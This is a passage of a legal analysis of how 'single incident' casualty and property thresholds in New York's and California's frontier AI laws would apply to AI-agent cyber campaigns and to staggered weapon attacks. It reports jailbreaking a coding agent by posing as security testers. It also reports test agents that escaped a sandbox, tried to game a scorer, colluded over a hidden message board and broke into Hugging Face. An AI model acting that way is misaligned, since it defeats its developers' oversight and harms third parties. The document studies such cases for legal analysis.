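The SEC also wanted to prevent companies from avoiding disclosure by splitting a series of related incidents into pieces that each look minor. That concern fits the AI acts better than the Ninth Circuit's does, because a developer that counts the forty break-ins separately may decide it has no catastrophic harm to report.

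Still, the SEC addressed the concern in the text of the rule. The added words may only have clarified what it already meant, since it said that "cybersecurity incident" should be construed broadly. But they give companies an explicit definition to follow, whereas California's legislature removed its comparable phrase, "scheme, or course of conduct", before passing SB 53.

### Recurring incidents in EU law

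The European Commission's *Recurring incidents* (2024), Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, contains the most precise test of the four. The regulation adds detail to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires certain organisations to report significant incidents. The regulation covers only digital businesses such as cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks.

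Under Article 4, incidents that are too small to be significant individually count as "one significant incident" if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the regulation's test for financial loss. The European Commission set that test at a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower.

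Suppose a cloud provider with €200 million in turnover has two outages four months apart, both caused by the same faulty server setting, and each costs it €300,000. The combined €600,000 loss exceeds the provider's €500,000 limit, so the outages count as one significant incident. If they were seven months apart, neither would be significant under the loss test.

The test applies regardless of who the attacker is, and even if there is no attacker. If two rival gangs exploited the same unpatched flaw, the incidents would have the same apparent root cause, but incidents caused by one gang using two unrelated flaws might not. The reason, according to the regulation's preamble, is that recurring incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in a provider's security. Because the root cause need only be apparent, a provider can apply the test before it finishes its investigation.

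The European Commission used the same six-month period and root-cause test in a parallel rule for financial firms. For those firms, EU law also defines an incident as "a single event or a series of linked events", a definition that the European Commission (2025) repeated in a regulation on reporting. In the AI debate, this definition could support the narrow reading, because it uses "single" to distinguish one event from a series, or the broad reading, because it counts a linked series as one incident.

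### A checklist for judging a campaign

Five facts recur in these rules and in the official explanations of them:

- **Common actor.** Did the same person, group or AI system control the attacks? The SEC's example of repeated attacks depends on this, and so does the federal definition of serial killings.
- **Common plan.** Did someone decide on the attacks together, or did the same attacker start afresh each time? The phrase "course of conduct" points to this kind of link.
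- **Shared method or cause.** Did the attacks use the same flaw, tool or stolen access? This is the main test in the EU regulation and in the SEC's example of several attackers.
- **Closeness in time.** Did the attacks overlap or follow closely? The computer-crime statute allows a year and the EU regulation six months.
- **Related targets.** Did the attacks hit the same company, or customers of the same supplier? The SEC and EU rules combine only events that affect one company.

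None of the rules requires all five, and closeness in time is never enough alone. The extortion group's forty break-ins clearly have a common actor and plan, and three months is well within both time limits. Whether they share a method depends on how the agents got in, and the only link between the targets may be that the same group chose them. The forty unconnected gangs share at most a tool and a time period.

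No AI statute uses this checklist to decide what counts as a single incident. The closest provision in AI law is the EU AI Act's definition of a "widespread infringement". One branch of it covers unlawful conduct with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. The definition concerns violations by companies that supply or use AI systems, and its main effect on reporting is to shorten the deadline. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidelines on reporting under the act that the act defines "serious incident" but not "incident".

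### The MOVEit thefts

Thousands of organisations use MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program for sending large files. In June 2023 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that a criminal group called Cl0p was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the program. The attacks began on 27 May, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI warn organizations that CL0P ransomware group exploits MOVEit Transfer vulnerability*. The group stole data from hundreds of MOVEit systems and later leaked some of it.

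*Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a running tally by the security company Emsisoft, became the standard count of victims. Its totals grew for months as more organisations disclosed that they had lost data.

| Date in 2023 | Organisations affected | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 597 | 39.7 million |
| 24 August | 988 | about 59.2 million |
| November | 2,620 | 77.2 million |

The 6 August figures come from Insurance Journal's *MOVEit Cyber Hack Spawned Around 600 Breaches but Isn't Done Yet* (2023), which also reported that Reuters had checked similar figures from a second analyst against public records. The 24 August figures come from SecurityWeek's *Nearly 1,000 Organizations, 60 Million Individuals Impacted by MOVEit Hack*, and the November figures from CyberMaterial's *MOVEit Hack Hits 2620 Organizations So Far* (2023). TechTarget noted that the tally is an estimate because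 it relies partly on what the criminals posted on their own website.

The totals also include indirect victims. SecurityWeek reported that the group broke into Zellis, a British payroll company, and so obtained data from Zellis's customers, including the BBC and British Airways. Even on the narrow reading, all the harm from the Zellis break-in would belong to one incident, so there would be fewer incidents than victims.

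Nobody has published a reliable measurement of the total loss. Trend Micro's *MOVEit Breach* (2023) put it at more than $10 billion by multiplying the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average breach cost per stolen record. That average comes from other breaches and includes costs, such as lost business, that may not be property damage.

The total cost would reach the AI acts' $1 billion threshold at an average of about $380,000 for each of the 2,620 organisations, or $13 for each person affected. It would exceed $1 billion even if the true cost per person were a tenth of IBM's average. It is less clear whether that cost counts as "damage to, or loss of, property", because an organisation still has its files after a thief copies them.

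People who followed the MOVEit thefts closely disagreed about how many incidents there were. Emsisoft calls the whole campaign "this incident", while Insurance Journal's article refers to one firm's work on "dozens of MOVEit related incidents".

The four rules also give different answers. The SEC and EU rules came too late to apply to thefts in May 2023, so their results are hypothetical.

| Rule | What must connect the events | Time limit | Result for MOVEit |
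|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings | a single incident, undefined | none stated | uncertain, and only by analogy |
| Computer-crime statute | related course of conduct | one year | all victims' losses count together in a federal prosecution |
| SEC definition | "related" | none stated | each company counts only its own harm |
| EU Article 4 | same apparent root cause | six months | each provider counts only its own loss, and only if it had at least two incidents |

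Nobody died in the MOVEit thefts, so the mass-killing definition applies only if "thefts" replaces "killings". Thefts that ran continuously over a few days would resemble one gunman moving between buildings, and a court could reasonably call them one incident. If the group had attacked a few organisations each week through the summer, the campaign would look more like the snipers' shootings.

The thefts are an easy case under the computer-crime statute. One group used one flaw against many computers, and prosecutors could combine all the losses from a one-year period. Often they would not need to, because a single victim's response costs would exceed the $5,000 minimum. They could also charge the group with stealing information for financial gain, which is a felony with no minimum loss.

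Under the SEC's rule, each affected public company would decide whether the theft was material to its own business. The rule covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a company that lost data through its payroll provider would have to consider that theft too. The SEC accepts that one incident can have many victims, since its explanation mentions "the same incident that affects multiple registrants" (public companies), but it doesn't add their losses together.

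Under the EU regulation, most MOVEit victims would have only one incident each, so Article 4 would not apply to them. A cloud provider that suffered two thefts within six months through the same flaw would combine the losses from both. If the regulation also combined losses across organisations, the whole campaign would easily count as one incident, since every theft had the same root cause.

On the checklist, the MOVEit attacks shared an actor, a plan and a method, happened close together in time, and hit related targets, since all of them relied on the same software. A similar campaign run by AI agents without human supervision would be one of the strongest cases for reading the single-incident test broadly. The word "single" would still be an obstacle, and it doesn't appear in the computer-crime statute's loss test.

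### Why the comparison is limited

Each rule's purpose affects how widely it groups events. The mass-killing definition concerns requests for federal help, while the loss test separates minor computer crimes from serious ones. The SEC's definition protects the investors of one company, and Article 4 is meant to reveal weak security at one provider. When explaining their rules, both the SEC and the European Commission acknowledged that definitions of "incident" vary with the needs of each area of law.

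The AI acts' property threshold is $1 billion, 200,000 times the $5,000 in the computer-crime statute. Combining losses to reach $5,000 mostly prevents trivial disputes over whether a serious hacker committed a serious crime, but combining them to reach $1 billion could change which dangers count as catastrophic. Legislators might therefore reasonably have wanted a stricter test in the AI acts.

The rules also rely on information held by different parties. A company hit by several attacks can examine its own systems and add up its costs, and a prosecutor can demand records from every victim. An AI developer can see the accounts and instructions its customers used, which may let it identify a common controller and a shared method before any victim could. But it has little direct knowledge of what the attacks cost. In the MOVEit case, more than two months after the thefts began, the public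 count was still less than a quarter of its November total.

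## Many intrusions at once by AI agents

Suppose a criminal group gives its AI agents a list of 300 firms and tells them to break in and wipe the data. The agents finish within two days, and each firm loses $4 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. Assume for now that the whole loss counts as property damage, that the agents run on a frontier model, and that nobody in the group does anything after giving the order. The only open question is then whether the intrusions count as one incident or many.

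The agents caused 300 incidents on the narrow reading, each with losses equal to 0.4 percent of the property threshold, and one incident on the broad reading. That single incident crosses the threshold at the 251st firm, because the statutes require more than $1 billion in losses and 250 firms lose exactly $1 billion.

Suppose the agents shut down the clinical systems of 40 hospitals in one night, and delayed treatment seriously injures two patients at each. The narrow reading gives 40 incidents with two casualties each. The broad reading gives one incident with 80, which passes the threshold at the 26th hospital. The single-incident requirement almost certainly applies to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, so the hospital case raises the same counting problem as the firms. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* paraphrases the definition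 so that only property damage has to come from a single incident, and on that version 80 injuries would be enough however a court counted the attacks.

The hospital total also depends on medical evidence. If half of the patients would have suffered the same injuries with the systems running, the attack injured 40 people and does not meet the threshold on either reading.

Both examples took place over a much shorter time than the forty break-ins over three months. That doesn't matter on the broad reading, which looks for a common plan, but it makes the narrow one somewhat harder to apply. A judge who defines an incident mainly by its limits in time could call two days of continuous attacks one event without asking who planned them, while a judge who counts a separate incident for each victim would still find 300.

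### Facts that change the count

The answer often depends on how the agents got in. Each row below changes the 300-firm example but keeps the loss at $4 million per firm.

| Changed fact | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reach 260 firms through one software supplier and break into 40 separately | met: $1.04 billion through the supplier | met: $1.2 billion |
| The agents reach only 200 firms through the supplier | not met: $800 million through the supplier | met: $1.2 billion |
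| Two unconnected groups attack 150 firms each | not met: $4 million per firm | not met: $600 million per group |
| The agents break in separately, then one command wipes all 300 networks | disputed: one command, 300 targets | met: $1.2 billion |
| The group spreads the attacks over six months | not met: $4 million per firm | met if the plan stays the same |

A chain of break-ins is harder to classify. If the agents use passwords from the first firm to enter the second, and so on through all 300, each break-in causes the next. A court could treat the chain as one incident without finding any plan, just as people call a fire that spreads through 300 buildings one fire. But if the agents would have got into the later firms without those passwords, someone reading the statute narrowly could again count each firm as a separate incident.

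Simultaneous outages at hospitals can be treated as one incident for a reason that mostly doesn't apply to firms. If one hospital's systems go down, ambulances can drive to the next, but if every hospital in a city goes down on the same night, there may be nowhere to drive, and the outages together cause injuries that no single outage would have caused. If 30 of the 40 hospitals served one city, a judge who favours the narrow reading could therefore still treat the 60 injuries there as the result of one incident. This argument would not apply if the hospitals were in 40 distant towns.

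### GTG-1002 and its 30 targets

In September 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against many targets at once. The roughly 30 organisations targeted included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

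Human operators chose the targets. The group's own software then split each attack into small tasks and passed them to separate copies of the model, which worked on several targets at the same time. The operators got past the model's training against harmful work by claiming to be security testers, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The model looked for weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

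Anthropic inferred those shares from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at the peak came several times a second. That pace is good evidence that nobody was typing each step. But the company could see only the work that ran through Claude, so any work the group did by hand elsewhere would lower the model's share. The model also made mistakes that slowed the operators, such as presenting passwords that didn't work as valid and public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

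Under the broad reading, GTG-1002's work was one incident. Under the checklist drawn from other laws, the intrusions shared an actor and a method and overlapped in time, but the targets had little in common. Under the narrow reading, each successful break-in was a separate incident. The model kept the work on each target separate, so the attacks ran in parallel without depending on one another, which supports this reading. Anthropic's wording would not help a court choose, because the company calls the whole operation a campaign but also uses "each active campaign" for the work on a single target. The harm was espionage, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests losses near $1 billion.

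The campaign is some evidence that 300 simultaneous intrusions are feasible, though that is far more than it achieved. If "a handful" means five, one attempt in six succeeded, and 300 successes would take about 1,800 attempts at that rate. Another campaign might succeed more often, because this group attacked well-defended organisations and used a model from 2025.

Human review would not slow the attackers much. Anthropic gives two sample sequences from the operation. In one, the model worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. In the other, the model spent two to six hours collecting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. If every victim required both reviews, 300 victims would take 35 to 150 hours of human work, not counting failed attacks, which ten people could complete in two days.

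Anthropic published another report on misuse on 1 September 2026. The malware-research index Malpedia tags it with 37 numbered groups. Anthropic was tracking that many groups, but a group can have a number without having attacked many victims at once.

### No meaningful human oversight

The 300-firm example assumed that nobody supervised the agents. A real group might well supervise them. The campaign could then fall outside the cyberattack category, whether or not the intrusions count as a single incident, because the category covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

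The word "no" governs all three nouns, so meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision is enough on its own to take conduct out of the category. Two law firms' paraphrases omit parts of this test. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes conduct "without meaningful human intervention", which leaves out oversight and supervision. That wording would include a campaign against the 300 firms in which a group leader watches the agents closely, ready to stop them, but never needs to intervene. The act's wording excludes that campaign because the leader is supervising the agents. Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, writes "no human oversight", which leaves out "meaningful". That wording would exclude a campaign in which a group member clicks "approve" 300 times without reading anything, because the clicks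 provide some human oversight. The act's wording may include that campaign because the oversight is hardly meaningful.

The condition doesn't specify whose oversight counts. A lawyer for the state could argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful" because it does nothing to protect the victims, but the wording is evidence against this reading. In the New York State Senate's print of the act, the next category covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the drafters named particular people when they meant them. Here they wrote only "human". Also, if a criminal's supervision never counted, the condition would exclude very few attacks, since most people who deliberately supervise a cyberattack are criminals.

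Some human involvement must also be too slight to count as meaningful intervention. Somebody nearly always starts an agent and gives it a goal. If that alone counted, the category would cover little beyond agents that attacked on their own initiative, most of which would already fall into the control category. So agents given a single order to attack 300 firms, with no human involvement afterwards, probably lack meaningful oversight.

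GTG-1002's operators did far more than give an order. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. Anthropic's wording could support either side, since one heading describes autonomous operations "with human supervision" and the summary mentions "minimal human oversight". But minimal oversight is still some oversight, and the operators' approvals decided whether a break-in went ahead, so the operation probably falls outside the cyberattack category.

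A prosecutor could challenge that conclusion by arguing that a few minutes of review after hours of machine work was a formality. That would be persuasive if the operators approved everything they saw, but Anthropic reports that they had to check the model's claims carefully because so many were false, which suggests real review. The prosecutor could also separate the approved steps from the rest, since the model scouted networks and tested passwords without guidance. But the approved step was the break-in, and the unsupervised scouting before it may not have been a cyberattack, a term New York's act doesn't define.

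The July 2025 draft of California's bill would probably have covered GTG-1002, because it required only "limited human intervention".

The oversight condition also makes the broad reading harder to apply. To show that 300 break-ins were one incident, the state would want evidence of a common plan, such as a leader who picked the targets, set the order and adjusted it as reports came in. That evidence would also show that a human was supervising. Evidence that the agents chose their own steps would help show that nobody was supervising, but it would make a common human plan harder to prove. A tightly run criminal team therefore satisfies the broad reading but fails the oversight condition, while a campaign that one person starts with one instruction satisfies both most easily.

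The group could also supervise 50 of the 300 break-ins closely and leave the other 250 to the agents. The unsupervised losses would then be exactly $1 billion, which is not enough. But the definition requires an incident "involving" a model that does one of the listed things, and on the broad reading the whole campaign is one incident that involves unsupervised attacks. The state could therefore argue for counting all $1.2 billion. A developer would answer that this lets the state count losses from any number of supervised break-ins as long as one was unsupervised, and a court might well limit the total to the losses the unsupervised attacks caused.

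### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure its models' abilities, in isolated environments and with some of its usual safeguards off. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet without permission, and looked for ways to pass the test.

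The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents left. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

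These counts are approximate because the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI set the scope of the review and left out how far the break-in went. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several parts of the system in under 13 hours.

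The harm OpenAI describes is very unlikely to approach either threshold, and whether the company had to report the attack for some other reason is a separate matter. The case is more useful for showing how to count incidents. Hundreds of attackers entered one company's systems over three days, and on the narrow reading that is one incident, just as seven hundred people who storm the same building take part in one riot. A court can treat the number of agents as evidence of scale and planning, but more agents don't mean more incidents.

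Hugging Face wasn't the only outside victim. OpenAI found that the agents had used a customer's account on another company's storage service to keep stolen credentials. One agent also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and agents later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. The storage account fits easily into the same incident because the agents used it to support the main attack. The Modal break-in is less clear because it happened on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face, while one of them was searching for test answers. Under a narrow reading of the single-incident test, it could be a separate incident that later became useful.

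OpenAI had to draw such boundaries itself. Agents also attacked the company's own network, and its report puts most of that activity in a separate section because it did not contribute to "the chain of events" that led to Hugging Face. Yet the report's introduction describes the exploitation of both companies' systems together. A developer that grouped events by causal chain would count 300 separate break-ins as 300 incidents unless one led to another, while a developer that grouped them by who carried them out would count them as one.

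### If the agents had chosen many targets

Suppose the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead used the same message board to divide up 300 firms, with each small team breaking into a different one. Under the narrow reading, there would again be 300 incidents. The intrusions would be one incident under the broad reading only if they had a common plan or controller, and the evidence of such a plan or controller would be mixed.

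METR found that the agents coordinated with one another. One agent sent the others hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed work on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received an assignment that traced back to that coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming tasks, pausing and vetoing. But the other 21 sampled agents had received no such assignment, and OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause.

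A court would have to decide whether that is one plan. New York's legislature defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", but it didn't use that language to define an incident, and AI agents are not persons under the act anyway. The better argument for one incident would be that the agents shared a goal, divided the labour and relied on one another's discoveries. The argument against it is that each agent had its own assigned task and could join or leave freely.

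This 300-firm version goes beyond what the agents did. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate a break-in without human direction, and GTG-1002 is good evidence that a model can work on many targets at once, but neither involved hundreds of successful intrusions. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with a commercial version, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, according to the summary by Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the review team. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The company has a stake in how people see the incident, but the short time the agents needed makes its forecast hard to dismiss.

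The oversight condition would be a much smaller obstacle here than it is for GTG-1002. OpenAI staff had set the tasks and monitored the test systems, so the company could argue that there was some supervision. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't link its agents to it until 20 July, so its monitoring was hardly meaningful supervision of the attack.

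The state wouldn't need to win the argument over human supervision if the agents had escaped from their test environment onto the internet. Such agents are evading their developer's control, and the control category has no oversight condition. GTG-1002 doesn't fit that category because the definition requires the model itself to evade control. The operators deceived Claude into helping them, but it was following its users' instructions. If escaped agents attacked 300 firms, the case would depend on whether the messages between the agents amounted to one plan.

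## Releases of a weapon spread over time and place

Suppose one person uses a frontier model's expert-level help to make a batch of a toxic chemical that does not spread from person to person. The attacker releases some of it in a different city each month from January through May. Each release seriously injures 15 people and kills nobody, so the campaign seriously injures 75.

Under the narrow reading, the releases are five incidents with 15 casualties each, far below the threshold of 51. Under the broad reading, they are a single incident that crosses the threshold in April, when the fourth release raises the total from 45 to 60.

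Human planning doesn't exclude a campaign of weapon releases from the definition, though it can exclude a cyberattack. The state could therefore use a notebook listing five cities and five dates as proof of one plan without weakening its case.

### Counting the help instead of the releases

The wording of the weapons category allows a court to treat the model's help as the incident. In that case, all 75 injuries arise from the help with one batch, and the campaign meets the threshold with no need to argue that the releases were coordinated.

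The result depends on what the model helped with and how often. Each release below seriously injures 15 people.

| Facts | Counting releases | Counting the model's help | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps make one batch, and the attacker uses it five times | not met: 15 each | met: 75 | met: 75 |
| The model helps with each release separately and with nothing else | not met: 15 each | not met: 15 each | met: 75 |
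| The model gives help once, with the last two releases only | not met: 15 each | not met: 30 | probably not met: the model contributed to 30 |
| The attacker uses the one batch five times in one city on one morning | probably met: 75 | met: 75 | met: 75 |
| Two unconnected people get the same help, and one makes three releases and the other two | not met: 15 each | not met: 45 and 30 | not met: 45 and 30 |

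A developer would object that nobody calls a conversation with a chatbot an incident, and that the attacker made five separate decisions to hurt people after the conversation ended. The second objection is weak because help with a weapon harms no one until somebody uses the weapon, so the category presupposes a later human decision. The first is stronger, partly because treating the conversation as the incident has an odd result. If the attacker kept some of the batch for ten years and then used it, the new injuries would belong to the same incident as the old ones.

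Counting incidents by instances of help also treats equally dangerous campaigns differently. An attacker who asks for everything at the start meets the threshold, while one who asks a new question before each release may not, despite getting more help. A court could avoid that result by treating all the help given to one user as a single continuous act, but that would come close to the broad reading.

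For a single batch, though, counting the help has more support in the text than the broad reading. Counting the help uses the conduct the acts name and needs no undefined standard of coordination. A developer could also apply this reading from its own records of the conversations.

### When the spacing matters

Spreading releases over time can change the legal result only if no single release kills or seriously injures more than 50 people but the releases together do. A contagious pathogen can easily exceed that number after one release.

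The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose a release infects 15 people and every infection causes serious injury. If R is 2, those 15 infect 30 others, who infect 60 more, for a total of 105. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out and the total approaches 15 ÷ (1 − R). That is 30 people when R is 0.5 and exactly 50 when R is 0.7, so one release passes the threshold only if R is above 0.7. Five releases with an R of 0.5 would injure 30 people each, or 150 in all, and the single-incident question would matter as much as it does for the chemical. The gap therefore consists mostly of agents that don't spread, that spread poorly, or that health authorities contain quickly.

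The single-incident test makes even less difference to a developer's forecast, because a model that can help someone make enough of a chemical to attack five cities can probably help the same person use all of it in one crowded place.

### Oregon, 1984

Three campaigns from public-health and court records show how real casualties would be counted. None involved AI, so each count assumes that a frontier model had given expert-level help.

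In September and October 1984, 751 people fell ill with salmonella after eating or working at restaurants around The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) linked most cases to ten restaurants. The illnesses came in two waves, from 9 to 18 September and from 19 September to 10 October. Members of a nearby religious commune had contaminated the food as part of a plan to keep voters home during a county election that November. Forty-five people went to hospital, and nobody died.

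California's act doesn't define "serious injury", and this case would depend on that definition before it depended on the meaning of "single incident". If only injuries that required a hospital stay counted, the campaign would fall six people short even on the broad reading of "single incident". If every infection counted, the average would be about 75 people per restaurant, and some restaurants would probably pass the threshold on their own.

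Two commune members pleaded guilty in 1986 to conspiring to tamper with consumer products. A conspiracy is one agreement, so the charge fits the idea of one operation. But health investigators first suspected infected restaurant workers, and the authorities established the plot only in 1985. For about a year, nobody outside the commune knew there was a plan, so they could not have applied the broad reading.

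### The two anthrax mailings, 2001

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes at least five envelopes of anthrax spores sent to news organisations and two US senators. The recovered letters were postmarked 18 September or 9 October 2001. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died.

*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) tied 11 of the 22 cases to the September letters and 8 to the October letters. The other three could not be assigned with certainty. Two people at the *New York Post* fell ill in late October, during the second wave, from handling the newspaper's September letter when it was moved, so grouping cases by date of illness would have put them in the wrong incident.

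Even if all 22 cases count as serious injuries, the total is below the threshold on both readings. Anthrax doesn't normally pass between people, but the spores spread through the mail. Some patients had no known contact with the attacker's letters, and the researchers suspected that other mail had picked up spores in the sorting machines. So even an agent that isn't contagious can harm people far from its target, and all of that harm arises from the original mailing.

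The property threshold is harder to judge. The FBI estimated the cleanup at $1 billion, including $130 million for the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011). Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal put the total at $320 million, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012). The acts require more than $1 billion, so a total of exactly that amount would not be enough. A court would also have to decide which costs are damage to property. Cleaning a mail centre that stayed shut for two years looks like repairing damage, but testing a building that turned out to be clean does not.

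If the true figure were slightly above $1 billion, the outcome would depend on the single-incident test, and nobody could apply the narrow reading precisely. Both mailings passed through the same sorting centre in Hamilton, New Jersey, which was closed from October 2001 to March 2005. There is no obvious way to divide the cost of cleaning that building between the September and October mailings.

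The Department of Justice wrote that the 2001 anthrax attacks "occurred on two separate occasions", which supports counting two incidents, but it also concluded that one man, the Army scientist Bruce Ivins, sent all the letters, which supports counting one. Prosecutors did not need to settle the number because they were preparing to charge him with using a weapon of mass destruction, an offence with no minimum number of victims. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before he was indicted, so no jury tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

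The gap between the 2001 anthrax mailings gave health officials a very brief chance to limit the harm. The authorities announced the first diagnosis on 4 October, and the sender posted the second set of letters between 6 and 9 October. About 32,000 people began preventive antibiotics, which Jernigan and colleagues think almost certainly prevented illness among Senate staff. Staggered releases may therefore do less damage than simultaneous ones, but only if someone recognises the first in time.

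### Aum Shinrikyo, 1994 and 1995

Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential part of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released it in five train cars on three Tokyo subway lines. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. The agency's figure of 140 comes from criminal trial records, but the medical study *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives about 660 injured for Matsumoto.

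*Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers 2014) reports that the Tokyo subway attack killed 12 people, severely injured 54 and moderately affected 980. The deaths and severe injuries total 66, so the attack passes the threshold by itself. It closely resembles the five-city example, but it took place within one rush hour, with an average of 13 deaths and severe injuries per train car. If each release counted as its own incident, there would be five incidents, and the threshold would be met only if at least 51 of those 66 casualties came from one car. That result is hard to defend, because people ordinarily speak of one Tokyo subway attack.

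It is less certain that the Matsumoto attack passes the threshold on its own. It does if at least 43 of the injuries were serious, which is about a third of the lower injury count but only 7 percent of the higher one.

The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks are a good test of the broad reading. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, called the subway attack part of "an ongoing campaign of terror" that began in Matsumoto. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the two as separate numbered events, and it states that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, instructed the followers who carried out the Matsumoto attack. The cult chose the Matsumoto neighbourhood because three judges hearing a lawsuit involving the cult lived there, whereas the subway attackers wanted to kill whoever was on the trains. The attacks had the same controller and weapon, but they had different targets and purposes and came almost nine months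 apart. A court that adopted the broad reading would have to decide whether a common controller is enough without a common plan. If it required a common plan, the attacks would probably count as two incidents.

| Attack | Killed or seriously injured | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon restaurants, 1984 | 45, counting hospital stays | not met | not met |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22, counting every case | not met | not met on casualties, uncertain on property |
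| Matsumoto, 1994 | 8 killed, serious injuries uncertain | uncertain | met if joined to Tokyo |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 66 | met, unless each train car is an incident | met |

The Oregon and anthrax campaigns each fall short of the casualty threshold even when their releases are counted together, while the Tokyo attack reaches it on its own. Three cases are too few to show that staggered campaigns rarely fall in the gap, where only the combined casualties reach the threshold. They do suggest that the gap is narrower than the 75-person example makes it look, and that the definition of "serious injury" can matter as much as that of "single incident".

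### Why researchers worry about several releases at once

Biosecurity researchers who write about multiple releases mostly worry about pandemics. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He writes that the world failed to contain Covid-19, and that a virus released in airports would spread faster. A person with a list of dangerous viruses could start outbreaks in several airports on the same day, which doesn't happen naturally. Lockdowns would struggle to contain so many outbreaks, and vaccines would take months at best. If essential workers then stayed at home, supplies of food, water and power could fail.

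Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the laboratory skills. But he thought they did not know which viruses could start a pandemic, since he knew of no credible example in 2022. He wrote that the outcome was not "especially likely", and based his case for action on the size of the harm.

The argument depends on someone having both the skill and the wish to kill on that scale. Esvelt cites as a precedent Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who started Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme. Endo shows that such a person can exist, but his case also suggests how hard the work was. The cult's attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths, and it killed with a chemical instead. Esvelt answers that the techniques have since become much easier.

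In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he distinguished such attacks from natural outbreaks by saying that "nature doesn't make combinatorial attacks". *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a follow-up from his group published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, extends the argument with two scenarios. In "Wildfire", a lethal and highly contagious virus appears in several travel hubs, and justified fear of infection stops essential services. In "Stealth", a slower agent infects much of the population before anyone notices it.

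These scenarios would satisfy the statutory test on either reading, because one release of one such virus could kill far more than 50 people. But a developer can reach that conclusion by considering a single outbreak, and the definition gives developers no reason to consider five. Five simultaneous outbreaks could do much more than five times the harm of one, because the same hospitals and laboratories would have to handle them all.

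### What AI adds for novices

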